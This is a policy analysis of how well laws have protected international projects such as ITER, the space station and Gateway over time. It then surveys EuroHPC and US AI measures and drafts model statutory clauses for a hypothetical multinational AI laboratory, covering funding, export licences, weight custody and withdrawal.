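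### Hostile appropriators and a supportive committee

Authorizing laws were least effective at constraining appropriators. Both fusion laws recommended large sums, and in both cases appropriations fell further short over time. Fusion research received 92% of the amount envisaged for fiscal 1982 and 76% for 1983. ITER received 65% of its authorized sum in 2021 and 46% in 2026. An authorizing committee may set its figures once, in a year when it is focused on the project, but appropriators reconsider theirs every year against everything else they have to fund.

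ITER's supporters had more success with House appropriators and with the money Congress provided outside the annual bills in 2022, neither of which depended on the authorizing law.

The station's record is weak evidence that an order to operate a project would remain effective if appropriators refused to fund it, because they have not tried to withhold the station's funding since Congress gave the order.

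### Supporters who change their minds

The Gateway clause was hard to evade, but its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, who was best placed to defend it, welcomed the Moon base instead. His committee gave up the SLS upgrades just as easily.

Support for the British aid target took longer to collapse, because Labour objected to the Conservatives' cut before planning a deeper one in office.

NASA and the British government both left the inconvenient law in place. Repeal would have required a vote, but they could ignore the law as long as nobody with power insisted on it. In the American system, a committee that still wants a project can hold hearings, block nominees or write the next bill more strictly. Without such a committee, the executive faces few consequences for a breach.

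### Contractors, hardware and jobs

Contracts, finished hardware and jobs may deserve some of the credit given to statutes. The station is the best example. It narrowly survived a 1993 House vote to cancel it, long before Congress gave it an end date, and it has supported jobs in Texas and Florida. The standard SLS also fits this explanation, because it was ready to fly and NASA had no replacement.

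Gateway is much harder to explain this way, because NASA cancelled Artemis hardware in 2026 despite the money already committed to it. The contract for Gateway's living quarters had reached $1.9 billion. Contracts for all the cancelled hardware came to $5.9 billion, according to the inspector general's memo reported by Dinner (2026) in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*.

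Northrop Grumman, which was building the living quarters, is adapting the module's electrical and mechanical parts for a new series of Moon base missions, according to *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon* (2026). A contractor that expects replacement work has less reason to fight for the original project. This suggests a narrower version of the argument, in which contracts may protect a company's income better than they protect any one programme. A foreign partner cannot count on the same treatment, and Europe is still paying to develop a module that no longer has a station to attach to.

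ITER also fits poorly, because one of Tennessee's senators did not support it even though its American office provided jobs in the state. The cuts to British aid and WHO dues are easier to explain, because many of the people who lost most from them could not vote in the countries that made them.

Hardware that was already in use seems to have mattered more than hardware that was still on order. The station had a crew on board and the standard rocket was ready to launch a crew, whereas Gateway and the upper stage were unfinished, late and over budget.

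### Laws that follow support

Legislatures tend to protect projects that are already popular, so a project's popularity, rather than the statute, could explain most of why it survives.

British aid fits this account closely, because spending reached 0.7% before the Act passed and fell once the parties changed their minds. The station also fits, since each of its later end dates began as a White House proposal.

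The WHO case differs because the notice period in the 1948 terms delayed the American exit long enough for the 2020 election to prevent it, regardless of how popular WHO was by then. International practice might have required some notice even without those terms.

The funding for two more SLS rockets is a mixed case. The law probably changed the outcome, but the rocket also had strong backing in Congress and suited NASA's own plans. The case is better evidence that funding written into law can defeat a budget proposal than that statutory language can protect a project after support for it fades.

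Gateway and the rocket come closest to a controlled comparison, because nearly identical clauses protected two projects with different levels of support. But measuring the effect of a statute would require two projects with equal support, only one of which was protected by law, and the table contains no such pair.

### Measuring a law's own effect

Comparing close votes is a way around this problem. A measure that gets 51% of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49%, so any large difference in what happens later probably comes from the result itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

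*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff, 2023) examines more than 800 policies put to referendums in American states since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed at first. Enacting a policy can evidently matter for a very long time, independently of how popular it was.

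It is less clear that the result carries over to international projects. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support, and thinks they persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. People could easily stop paying attention to Canada's station law, which needs no annual renewal, but this is much less likely with ITER because appropriators have to consider it every year. Freitas-Groff also found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people or received more news coverage before the vote.

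The evidence on Congress comes from a much smaller sample of federal legislation, in which Freitas-Groff found that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form. If that pattern holds, winning the first vote may have little long-term benefit. The same may be true of funding decisions, which legislators can settle at any amount between nothing and the full request.

### How soon Congress changes its laws

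Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, estimated how political conditions affect the probability that Congress will amend a significant law. They found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. They emphasized two conditions at enactment, divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the probability of amendment.

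A follow-up project also found that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government. Its report is on Grantome, a database of research grants.

These findings suggest that support from both parties does not always make a law safer, probably because a compromise between parties with different aims leaves each with something to change later. The station, by contrast, was a project that both parties wanted for much the same reasons.

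Amendment is also a poor measure of whether a commitment held, because it includes changes that strengthen a law. Congress has amended the station's end date twice, each time to keep the station longer. It also raised the ITER sums in the Energy Act of 2020 within two years. Maltzman and Shipan's findings would lead one to expect such an early change to a law passed by a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, but this one strengthened the commitment. The Gateway clause, by contrast, would look perfectly durable by this measure.

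### How long programmes survive

A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They found that programmes were cut, altered and terminated at high rates, and that these rates rose when control of Congress switched parties. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration, the year after Congress passed the 1980 fusion law.

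Even a small annual risk becomes large over the life of a research facility. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving fifteen years is the chance of surviving one year raised to the fifteenth power. The rates below are illustrative, not the study's estimates.

| Annual chance of termination | Calculation | Chance of surviving 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99^15 | 86% |
| 2% | 0.98^15 | 74% |
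| 5% | 0.95^15 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.90^15 | 21% |

To have an 80% chance of lasting fifteen years, a programme would need to keep its annual risk down to about 1.5%.

The same arithmetic can include changes of party control. Suppose these changes double the annual risk from 3% to 6% in five of the fifteen years. The chance of survival is then 0.97^10 × 0.94^5, or 54%, instead of 63%. The House changed hands four times between 2007 and 2023, so a fifteen-year project will probably go through more than one such change.

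The risk of repeal probably also varies with a law's age. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* analyzed landmark American laws and found that the likelihood of repeal rises for about ten years and then steadily declines. If international projects follow the same pattern, the risk would peak at around ten years, when a large facility might still be under construction, with most of its costs incurred and no results.

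### Money without a current authorization

A programme can also continue after its authorization expires. About 35% of the expired authorizations that the Congressional Budget Office identified for fiscal 2026 still had appropriations linked to them, worth $494 billion. The office cautions that some of the other programmes with expired authorizations may also have received money that it did not identify. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire before the end of the year.

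The practice is well established. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* reported 1,264 expired authorizations and $516 billion linked to them. Over the next two years, the number of expired authorizations grew by 14%, while the money linked to them fell by 4%.

Congress spends hundreds of billions of dollars on programmes whose authorizations have lapsed, while giving ITER less than half of the sum in a current authorization. An up-to-date funding recommendation therefore appears to have little influence on appropriators. The office's count is not evidence about the station's 2030 date, however, because that date is part of an order to operate the station, not a funding recommendation.

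### Limits for international projects

None of these studies was designed to measure how foreign partners change a project's chances. Partners can make leaving more expensive, as they did through ITER's exit terms, which should reduce the risk that any one government will leave. But an international project also depends on several governments. Five partners run the space station. If each had an independent 80% chance of staying for fifteen years, the chance that all five would stay would be 0.8^5, or 33%.

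Each government's decision to stay or leave affects the others' decisions. A departure leaves the remaining governments with a larger bill, and an early promise to stay may encourage others to stay. The station's partners have extended their participation in several rounds, but that is too little evidence to estimate the size of either effect.

Continued participation is also a low standard, because a country can remain in a project without delivering the money or hardware its partners are waiting for. The United States remained in ITER in fiscal 2008, even though Congress provided nothing for the country's contribution.

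## Existing laws and proposals on joint AI work between countries

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the closest thing to a joint AI project already operating under its own law. Through this public body in Luxembourg, the European Union and 39 countries buy and run supercomputers together. Since 2024, it has also supported computing centres designed for AI. The United States is not a member. American statutes encourage AI cooperation with allies but do not commit the country to a project of this kind.

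### How EuroHPC gets its money

The EU's member governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, set up the present version of EuroHPC in July 2021 with *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). EU regulations apply directly in every member country, so no national parliament had to pass its own law for EuroHPC to exist. EuroHPC can own computers and appear in court, and its mandate runs until December 31, 2033.

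The regulation allowed up to €3.08 billion from the EU budget, provided that the participating countries together contributed at least as much. Industry associations and their members were to add at least €900 million. An amendment in January 2026 raised the EU's maximum to €4.12 billion, with the same matching condition.

These sums are probably more secure than the amounts Congress authorized for ITER, but they are upper limits, and actual funding can be lower. The EU's share comes from three programmes in its 2021–2027 budget framework, which the member governments had to adopt unanimously. EuroHPC must adjust its budget each year to what the EU's annual budget provides.

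National contributions are less certain. Each country decides its own amount, and for research grants it makes only an "indicative commitment" each year. The terms for hosting a supercomputer are much firmer. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines. The host country, alone or with others, must document its commitment to pay the rest until EuroHPC sells the machine, scraps it or hands it over. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over the hosting agreement.

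If a member does not pay, EuroHPC's director sets a deadline in writing. The member loses its votes until it pays, and the governing board can expel it once the deadline passes. The other members do not have to cover the gap. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may also cut or suspend the EU's contribution if members other than the EU pay late or too little. This protects the EU budget, but one country's shortfall could cost the project money from both that country and the EU.

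The EU holds half the votes on the governing board. General decisions need both its vote and at least half of the countries' votes.

### AI factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC's founding regulation was mainly about scientific computing. In June 2024 the EU governments amended it to add "AI factories" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The amendment let EuroHPC give AI start-ups their own form of access to its machines and designate an existing supercomputing centre as an AI factory if the centre had enough capacity to train large general-purpose models.

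The next step was the "AI gigafactory", a much larger centre for training and running the most advanced models. The Commission sent its proposal to the governments on July 15, 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The European Parliament, whose vote on such regulations is only advisory, backed it by 604 votes to 37 that December, according to its *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). All the governments voted in favour on January 16, 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). The change took effect four days later, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026).

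The European process took six months. Congress wrote a 2030 end date into the space station law more than three and a half years after the Senate first voted for it. Europe was faster partly because the body already existed and the governments only had to give it a new task.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out who pays for gigafactories. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical gigafactory with €5 billion of computing equipment and assumes that the EU pays the maximum.

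| Who pays | Rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure | €850 million |
| Participating countries | At least as much as the EU | At least €850 million |
| The consortium that builds and runs the centre | The remaining investment, plus all operating costs | Up to €3.3 billion, plus operating costs |

A member country must promise its share before EuroHPC opens the competition for sites. With ITER, the United States signed the agreement first, in 2006, and then provided nothing towards its contribution in fiscal 2008. A government can still break a promise made in advance, but the other funders know what each government has offered before they choose a site.

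The EU and each participating country receive computing time in proportion to their contributions, which gives them a measurable return and an incentive to pay. That incentive hardly exists at the World Health Organization, where the main penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of a vote. Instead of buying equipment, the EU can commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value, which guarantees the consortium a customer for at least five years.

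A body made up of the public funders (the Commission and the contributing countries) must approve any change in a gigafactory's ultimate ownership, any move of its critical assets outside the EU, and any significant change in its strategic purpose. The Gateway law gave the project's foreign partners no similar veto over NASA's shift to a Moon base.

Parliament wanted the law to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The governments left out the number and required only "sufficient capacity" for very large models. That wording will stay suitable for longer because AI hardware changes every year or two, but it also makes it easier for EuroHPC to accept a smaller centre.

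Funding lags behind the law. EuroHPC opened the competition for up to seven AI gigafactories on July 30, 2026. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reported a target of more than €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed at that point. In mid-November, Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was still describing the seven gigafactories as a plan.

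The schedule is also tight. The Commission wants the centres running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The EU's current budget framework ends in 2027, before any centre is due to open. If the centres open on time, the minimum five years of EU ownership or guaranteed access would last until mid-2033, a few months before EuroHPC's mandate expires.

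Smaller groups of at least three EU countries can also use the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for joint digital projects. A 2026 progress report published by the Council of the European Union covers these consortia and EuroHPC.

### Members from outside the EU

Twelve of the 39 countries listed on EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* page are outside the EU, including Canada, Israel, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The UK joined in May 2024, according to its government, and Albania and Moldova later became the 36th and 37th participating countries.

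A country outside the EU can apply to join EuroHPC if it is associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, two EU spending programmes that non-EU countries can join by agreement. It must accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing and explain how its national computing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. The governing board then decides whether to admit it. Admission does not require the regulation to be amended or every existing member to ratify the decision, so EuroHPC can expand much more easily than a treaty organisation such as NATO.

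The association requirement ties membership to a country's wider relations with the EU. Switzerland broke off talks on a broader agreement with the EU in 2021 and then spent several years outside Horizon Europe. The 2021 regulation named Switzerland as a member only on condition that it became associated with one of the programmes.

Members from outside the EU also have fewer rights. EuroHPC's supercomputers and gigafactories must be in EU countries. When the board selects a gigafactory, countries hold half of the votes, and only EU countries share that half. A British or Canadian research group can take part only in activities funded by a programme its country has joined.

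Companies from countries outside EuroHPC face restrictions on joining a gigafactory consortium. The 2026 amendment created a "Cooperation Agreement" that would normally lift these restrictions for companies from a country that signs one. An American company could take part without the United States joining EuroHPC if the United States signed such an agreement or if the company met security conditions set for a particular competition.

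Members can leave EuroHPC easily. A member must give six months' notice, half the period in the space station agreement, and can withdraw the notice until the six months are up. A departing member owes only what EuroHPC had approved or incurred before the notice. ITER's members, by contrast, still owe their share of construction costs after they leave.

EuroHPC can manage with a short notice period because most of its members are replaceable. The EU provides up to half the public money, and each host country is separately committed to the machine it hosts. The EU is the exception, because its withdrawal would automatically dissolve EuroHPC. A joint AI project that depended on the United States for most of its chips or money would be similarly vulnerable to a US withdrawal, and an American president is more likely to change course suddenly than 27 governments acting together.

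### American laws and bills

The United States has several measures that mention AI cooperation with other countries or bear on it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Work with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Law since January 2021 | Lists support for cooperation with "strategic allies" among the initiative's activities |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department office, created by executive action | Works with foreign counterparts on testing and standards |
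| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 | Expired in January 2025 | Would have ordered the government to form a coalition with like-minded countries |
| Defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 | Law since December 2024 | Pentagon working group on AI initiatives with allies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | None of the signatories is a foreign government |
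| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not law | Mainly a domestic ban, which could also cover American work on a joint project |

The National AI Initiative Act is the broadest of these. It coordinates federal AI research and supports cooperation with allies on research, the assessment of AI systems and shared resources. But agencies are to cooperate only "as appropriate", and the act names no partner, facility or contribution. A president who opposed a joint project could decide that cooperation was not appropriate. The initiative is due to end ten years after the act became law.

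The act also defines AI very broadly. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. Both a weather model and the most advanced chatbot would qualify. Such a broad definition is harmless in a law about research coordination, but partners would learn very little from it about what a joint project was meant to build.

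The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models, is the most natural American counterpart for foreign AI institutes. Its legal footing is weak because the executive branch could create and change it without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, under that agency's general powers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and tasked it with resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered a burden on American technology.

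The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the institute a statutory basis. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the bill, and the Senate commerce committee approved it in July 2024. It would have directed named executive branch officials to build a coalition with like-minded governments on AI innovation and standards, and to support joint research with other countries. These requirements were firmer than the encouragement in the 2020 act. The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate.

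Congress has put smaller provisions into the annual defence acts. The fiscal 2025 act provides for a working group to coordinate military AI projects with allies. The fiscal 2026 act created a Pentagon committee to study the consequences of much more advanced AI, but this is planning for the American armed forces and involves no commitment to partners. The fiscal 2027 bill was still before Congress in early December 2026.

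### The White House Accord and the proposed ban

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions for the companies to police themselves.

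On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The administration has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding audits might help a joint project that bought models or computing from these companies. But the accord gives foreign governments no right to see the results, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise without breaking a statute.

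Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems that greatly exceed human abilities or have certain listed "precursor" traits. If Congress passed it, a joint international project to build such systems in the United States would probably need an exemption. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason.

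### Diplomatic statements in 2026

The Trump administration has publicly favoured cooperation between governments but not shared control. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the US delegation promoted American AI exports and "the rejection of global governance" at the February summit. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

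In the same month, the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, endorsed the "Kyoto Vision" for using AI in science, which is the statement most relevant to a joint project. They want to give researchers more access to advanced computing and to experiment with new ways of funding research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The endorsement cannot release American money, but a later agreement could cover shared computing for scientists, which is close to what EuroHPC already does.

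The Group of 20 has focused on growth and regulation. The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina on September 2, presents AI as a way to raise productivity and speed up industrialization. All 20 members, including China and Russia, also endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation. Their leaders were due to consider the principles in Florida in December.

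### Three designs for a joint project

Researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, which trusted countries outside the EU could join. The laboratory would be modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose treaty requires member countries to pay shares based on national income.

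The think tank estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. That is about four times the EU's maximum required contribution to EuroHPC and the participating countries' minimum match combined, and that money is spread over a much longer period. EuroHPC's legal form could probably accommodate such a laboratory, but finding the money would be harder, and national parliaments would have to provide much of it.

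Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought drew on a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members' votes depended largely on how much they invested, which let the United States keep a leading role while sharing the system with other countries. Eleven countries began under interim agreements in 1964 and settled the permanent terms later. This approach is an attractive precedent for AI because the technology develops faster than countries can negotiate treaties.

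Intelsat's American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares, so the project did not depend on annual appropriations. The project still depended on Congress, which passed a law in 2000 to push Intelsat towards privatization. A private company took over Intelsat the following year.

The same approach might suit AI, where companies already own most of the advanced computing capacity and the EU expects private investors to pay about two-thirds of the cost of its gigafactories. But it would replace the risk that an appropriations committee withholds funding with the risk that investors lose interest. Private owners may also resist safety rules that reduce their returns.

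The strictest of the designs is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Only a single secure facility, supported by the consortium's member states, would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would face a limit on the computing power used to train a model.

Their short outline has little on how members would divide the cost. The design would require more of domestic law than the other two, because each country would have to ban its own companies from exceeding the limit and inspect them. A government could pay its full share of the facility and still undermine the project by failing to enforce the ban at home.

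## Clauses a law on joint AI project membership would need

No American law commits the country to a joint AI project, so a drafter would have to borrow wording from laws on space, fusion, health and defence. The model clauses below are for an invented body, the Allied AI Laboratory, which the United States and eight other governments agree in May 2028 to fund and run together. It trains advanced AI models at sites in several member countries. The American share of its costs is $10 billion over fiscal years 2029 to 2033.

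NASA once went five years without a new authorization law, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Companies own most of the computing power and employ most of the specialists, so an order to a government official can secure only part of what the project needs. A member may also have to stop work within hours if a model behaves dangerously, so a law designed to keep a project going has to allow such a stop.

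### Defining the project

NASA planned to spend Gateway's money on a Moon base while keeping Gateway's name in its budget, so a name alone is a poor way to define a project. Congress has used other definitions. In 2010 it defined the Space Launch System by ownership and function, as a "government-owned civil launch system" for taking people beyond low Earth orbit. In the 2025 budget law, it defined Gateway as the programme that existed on the day of enactment, and identified the vehicle that will bring down the space station by its contract number.

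Definitions like these would soon become outdated in an AI law, because a programme fixed by statute in 2028 might be building an obsolete kind of model by 2030. A technical threshold has the same problem. Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for building AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. Under the draft, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, but the project could change that number as methods improved.

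Who controls the work is a more durable test than what the machines can do.

> "Laboratory" means the organisation that the Agreement of May 12, 2028 establishes. Work belongs to the Laboratory only if the member governments jointly direct it and all of them may use its results. A change of name, site or computing method does not alter this definition.

The drafter should give the agreement's title as well as its date. FindLaw's copy of the ITER clause dates the ITER agreement April 25, 2007, five months after the members signed it.

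A president could still change the project by renegotiating the agreement. The law could follow the Bretton Woods Agreements Act by requiring Congress to approve any amendment that reduces another member's vote or access. This clause would help preserve the nine governments' joint control of the laboratory, but it would not ensure that the laboratory does important work.

### Joining, and who is responsible

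The 2005 ITER law provided that the Energy Secretary "may negotiate" an agreement, which left the executive to decide whether to join. Congress can remove most of that discretion by approving an agreement only after negotiators have signed it.

> Congress approves the Agreement. The President shall notify the other members of American acceptance within 60 days. The Under Secretary for Science shall carry out the responsibilities of the United States under the Agreement. If that post is vacant, the senior career official in the Office of Science shall do so.

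The third sentence follows the 2020 ITER text, which gives the same duty to a named director. The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because it runs large supercomputers and handles classified work. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre knows the models better but has no statutory basis. The drawback of choosing the Energy Department is that it would probably also run any national AI project, which would compete with the Laboratory for chips and staff.

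A president might refuse to send the acceptance, claiming sole control of diplomacy. The president whose officials negotiated the agreement is unlikely to do this, so Congress should act while that president is still in office. A later president could still dismiss the Under Secretary, and the vacancy rule only ensures that someone has the duty.

### Five years of money

The sums Congress authorized for ITER were only recommendations, and the foreign aid withheld in 2025 expired before any court could secure its release. A drafter could address both problems by appropriating half the American share in the law itself and setting yearly deadlines for committing the money.

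> This Act appropriates $5,000,000,000 for the Laboratory, to remain available until expended. The Under Secretary shall obligate at least $1,000,000,000 of it by March 31 of each fiscal year from 2029 to 2033. This Act authorizes a further $5,000,000,000 in annual appropriations for those years.

The March deadline is meant to put each year's minimum under contract before a president could attempt a pocket rescission. The 2025 budget law also required NASA to pay out all the money it received under the law by September 30, 2034, five years after the last date for committing it. A payment deadline discourages an agency from letting work fall behind after signing the contracts on time, though it could hurt a project that is late for good reasons.

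An agency can meet a spending minimum and still weaken a project, as NASA's Constellation programme showed in 2010. Congress had barred NASA from using that year's exploration money for the "termination or elimination" of any part of Constellation, which was to return astronauts to the Moon. President Obama then proposed cancelling the programme. NASA told members of Congress that it would "pace, rather than terminate" the contracts and give low priority to hardware that only Constellation could use. It planned to add almost no money to the contract for one rocket's first stage and to shrink other contracts.

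GAO's *NASA Constellation Program and Appropriations Restrictions, Part II* (2010) found no violation. GAO used a dictionary definition of "terminate" and reasoned that NASA was still spending on all five parts of the programme listed in its budget. By June 30 NASA had obligated 83% of the year's exploration money, compared with 73% by the same date in each of the two previous years.

Cancellation costs also strained the budget. NASA estimated that ending the Constellation contracts could cost $994 million, and said that including this sum left the programme $991 million short for the rest of the year. Four of the five main contractors told GAO that NASA had previously agreed to cover such costs even beyond the money allotted to a contract. An agency can therefore slow a project by setting aside money for its possible cancellation.

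> The Under Secretary shall not end, indefinitely pause or substantially reduce any part of the Laboratory's approved annual plan. Money reserved for cancellation costs does not count towards the yearly minimum.

The word "pause" matters because of Gateway, which The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) described as "paused indefinitely". A percentage would be clearer than "substantially", which would invite argument. The fiscal 2010 spending law (U.S. Congress, 2009), for example, made a 10% cut to a programme one of the triggers for notifying appropriators.

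### Computing, staff and data

The Laboratory needs computing time at least as much as cash. A promised share of the United States government's best machines would hold its value better than a promise of a fixed quantity of computing, which would soon lose its value. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a fixed number of operations would cost the United States about 18% of its original price after five years (2^−2.5).

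> Each year the Under Secretary shall reserve for the Laboratory at least 20% of the capacity of the Department's most capable AI computing systems, including leased systems. The Under Secretary shall assign at least 150 qualified staff to the Laboratory and give it the federal data that the Department uses to train its own models, except data that another law protects.

The department may own only a small part of the country's advanced chips, so a share of its chips could be very small. The law would have to use contracts to reach chips owned by companies.

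> By January 31, 2029, the Under Secretary shall sign contracts of at least five years for computing time. Each contract shall give the Laboratory's reserved time priority over the contractor's own use and allow a court to order the contractor to deliver that time.

Without the last phrase, a company could decide that training its own next model was worth more than the damages it would owe. Companies may demand a high price for giving up that choice. Congress could later protect a signed contract by citing the contract's number, as it did for the space station vehicle. However, that would tie the Laboratory to one supplier.

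Staff are harder to secure than computers because the government can assign its own employees but not a company's, and the best researchers can resign. Forethought argues that an international project might recruit Americans who would be reluctant to work for a purely national one. This seems plausible, but pay and access to computing would probably matter as much.

### Export licences and classified information

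Advanced chips, software and technical data may need a Commerce Department licence before they leave the United States. A hostile executive could fund the Laboratory in full and still cripple its foreign sites by not answering licence applications. In 2010 Congress recognised a need for export rules that let the United States cooperate efficiently in space, but it put this in the law's findings, which are not binding.

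An authorizing law already has some value under export rules. One exception, set out in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers cooperative programmes with foreign governments that are "authorized by law" and that the president can control by other means. Exporters can use it without applying for a licence if they meet several conditions:

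- The agreement is in force.
- The exporter has a contract with an American agency to supply the items for the programme.
- The head of the responsible agency, or a delegate, has approved the items, the recipients and any restrictions in writing.
- The items are not on the control lists for chemical and biological weapons.

The contract condition would exclude a chip company that sold directly to a partner's data centre. The approval condition would let a hostile agency head stop shipments by declining to sign.

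The space station has its own exception, but it covers only one category of space hardware needed at a launch site within 45 days. Commerce created it in 2010 after finding "a low risk of diversion and a high benefit," according to the rule published on govinfo. That reasoning would be harder to apply to AI because hardware launched to the station is difficult to steal, while a thief could resell chips or copy a trained model without anyone noticing.

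> An export to a Laboratory site in a member country belongs to a cooperative program that this Act authorizes, whether or not the exporter has a federal contract. The Under Secretary shall approve or refuse the export within 30 days, and may refuse only for a specific risk of diversion described in the refusal.

An official determined to block shipments could describe a risk every time, but the 30-day limit would at least produce refusals that Congress and the partners could count.

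Classified information raises the same difficulty in a sharper form, because the executive decides both what is secret and who receives clearance.

> The Under Secretary shall give cleared staff from member countries the classified information they need for their assigned work, under security agreements in force.

Forethought would build its project around the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, partly because they already share sensitive information. It would add Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea because they help make chips, and those four might need new security agreements. A president could also classify the Laboratory's results so highly that partners lost access to work they had paid for. Courts would be reluctant to second-guess that decision, so partners would have better protection if the agreement required members to decide together how to classify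 joint results.

### Custody of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If all the weights are stored in one country, that country's government could leave the project and keep the model. The International Space Station's partners did not face a comparable risk, because no member could withdraw and take the station with it.

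Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the nine founding members, so that nobody could unlock a model unless two-thirds of the members agreed.

> The Under Secretary shall not decrypt a Laboratory model, or help anyone else do so, unless at least six of the nine member governments agree.

Under this rule, the other eight governments could unlock a model without the United States, but the United States would need their cooperation to unlock one. A president who withdrew the United States from the project would lose access to the models, which might deter withdrawal more effectively than any ban.

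Forethought's condition "if technically feasible" matters because a data centre ordinarily has to decrypt a model to run it. Forethought would put half the project's computing in the United States, where a government that controls the building, or a contractor's employee, might copy the weights while the model is in use. The rule also lets any four governments deny a model to everyone else.

### Leaving

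The NATO law, available on govinfo, is the obvious starting point for a limit on leaving, but other members might still treat a withdrawal notice that violates the limit as valid. In 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave the World Health Organization, and the organization's members accepted it. Congress could likewise write a limit on leaving into the terms on which the United States joins the Laboratory.

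> The President shall not give notice of withdrawal unless Congress has approved it by law after receiving 180 days' warning. The American acceptance of the Agreement shall state that a notice without that approval has no effect.

Partners could then reject an unapproved withdrawal notice without interpreting the American Constitution. They might ask for the same protection against their own leaders, or object that American politics would decide whether a notice was valid. A president might argue that Congress cannot restrict withdrawal at all. Partners might also prefer to let an unwilling member go.

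The 1948 terms also required payment, which the United States did not make. Setting the money aside at the start would reduce that risk.

> Within 30 days after the United States joins, the Under Secretary shall pay $1,500,000,000 into an escrow account held outside the Treasury. If the United States leaves, the trustee shall pay the Laboratory what the United States owes, up to that amount.

The sum equals the planned first-year American contribution and would be in addition to the $10 billion. Members of Congress would reasonably object to leaving so much money idle.

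### Reports and lawsuits

A report as late as NASA's 2025 spending plan could describe machines that the Laboratory no longer used.

> Each quarter the Under Secretary shall send Congress and the member governments, on the same day, a report of the money obligated, the computing time delivered and the exports refused. If a report is more than 30 days late, the Comptroller General shall prepare it.

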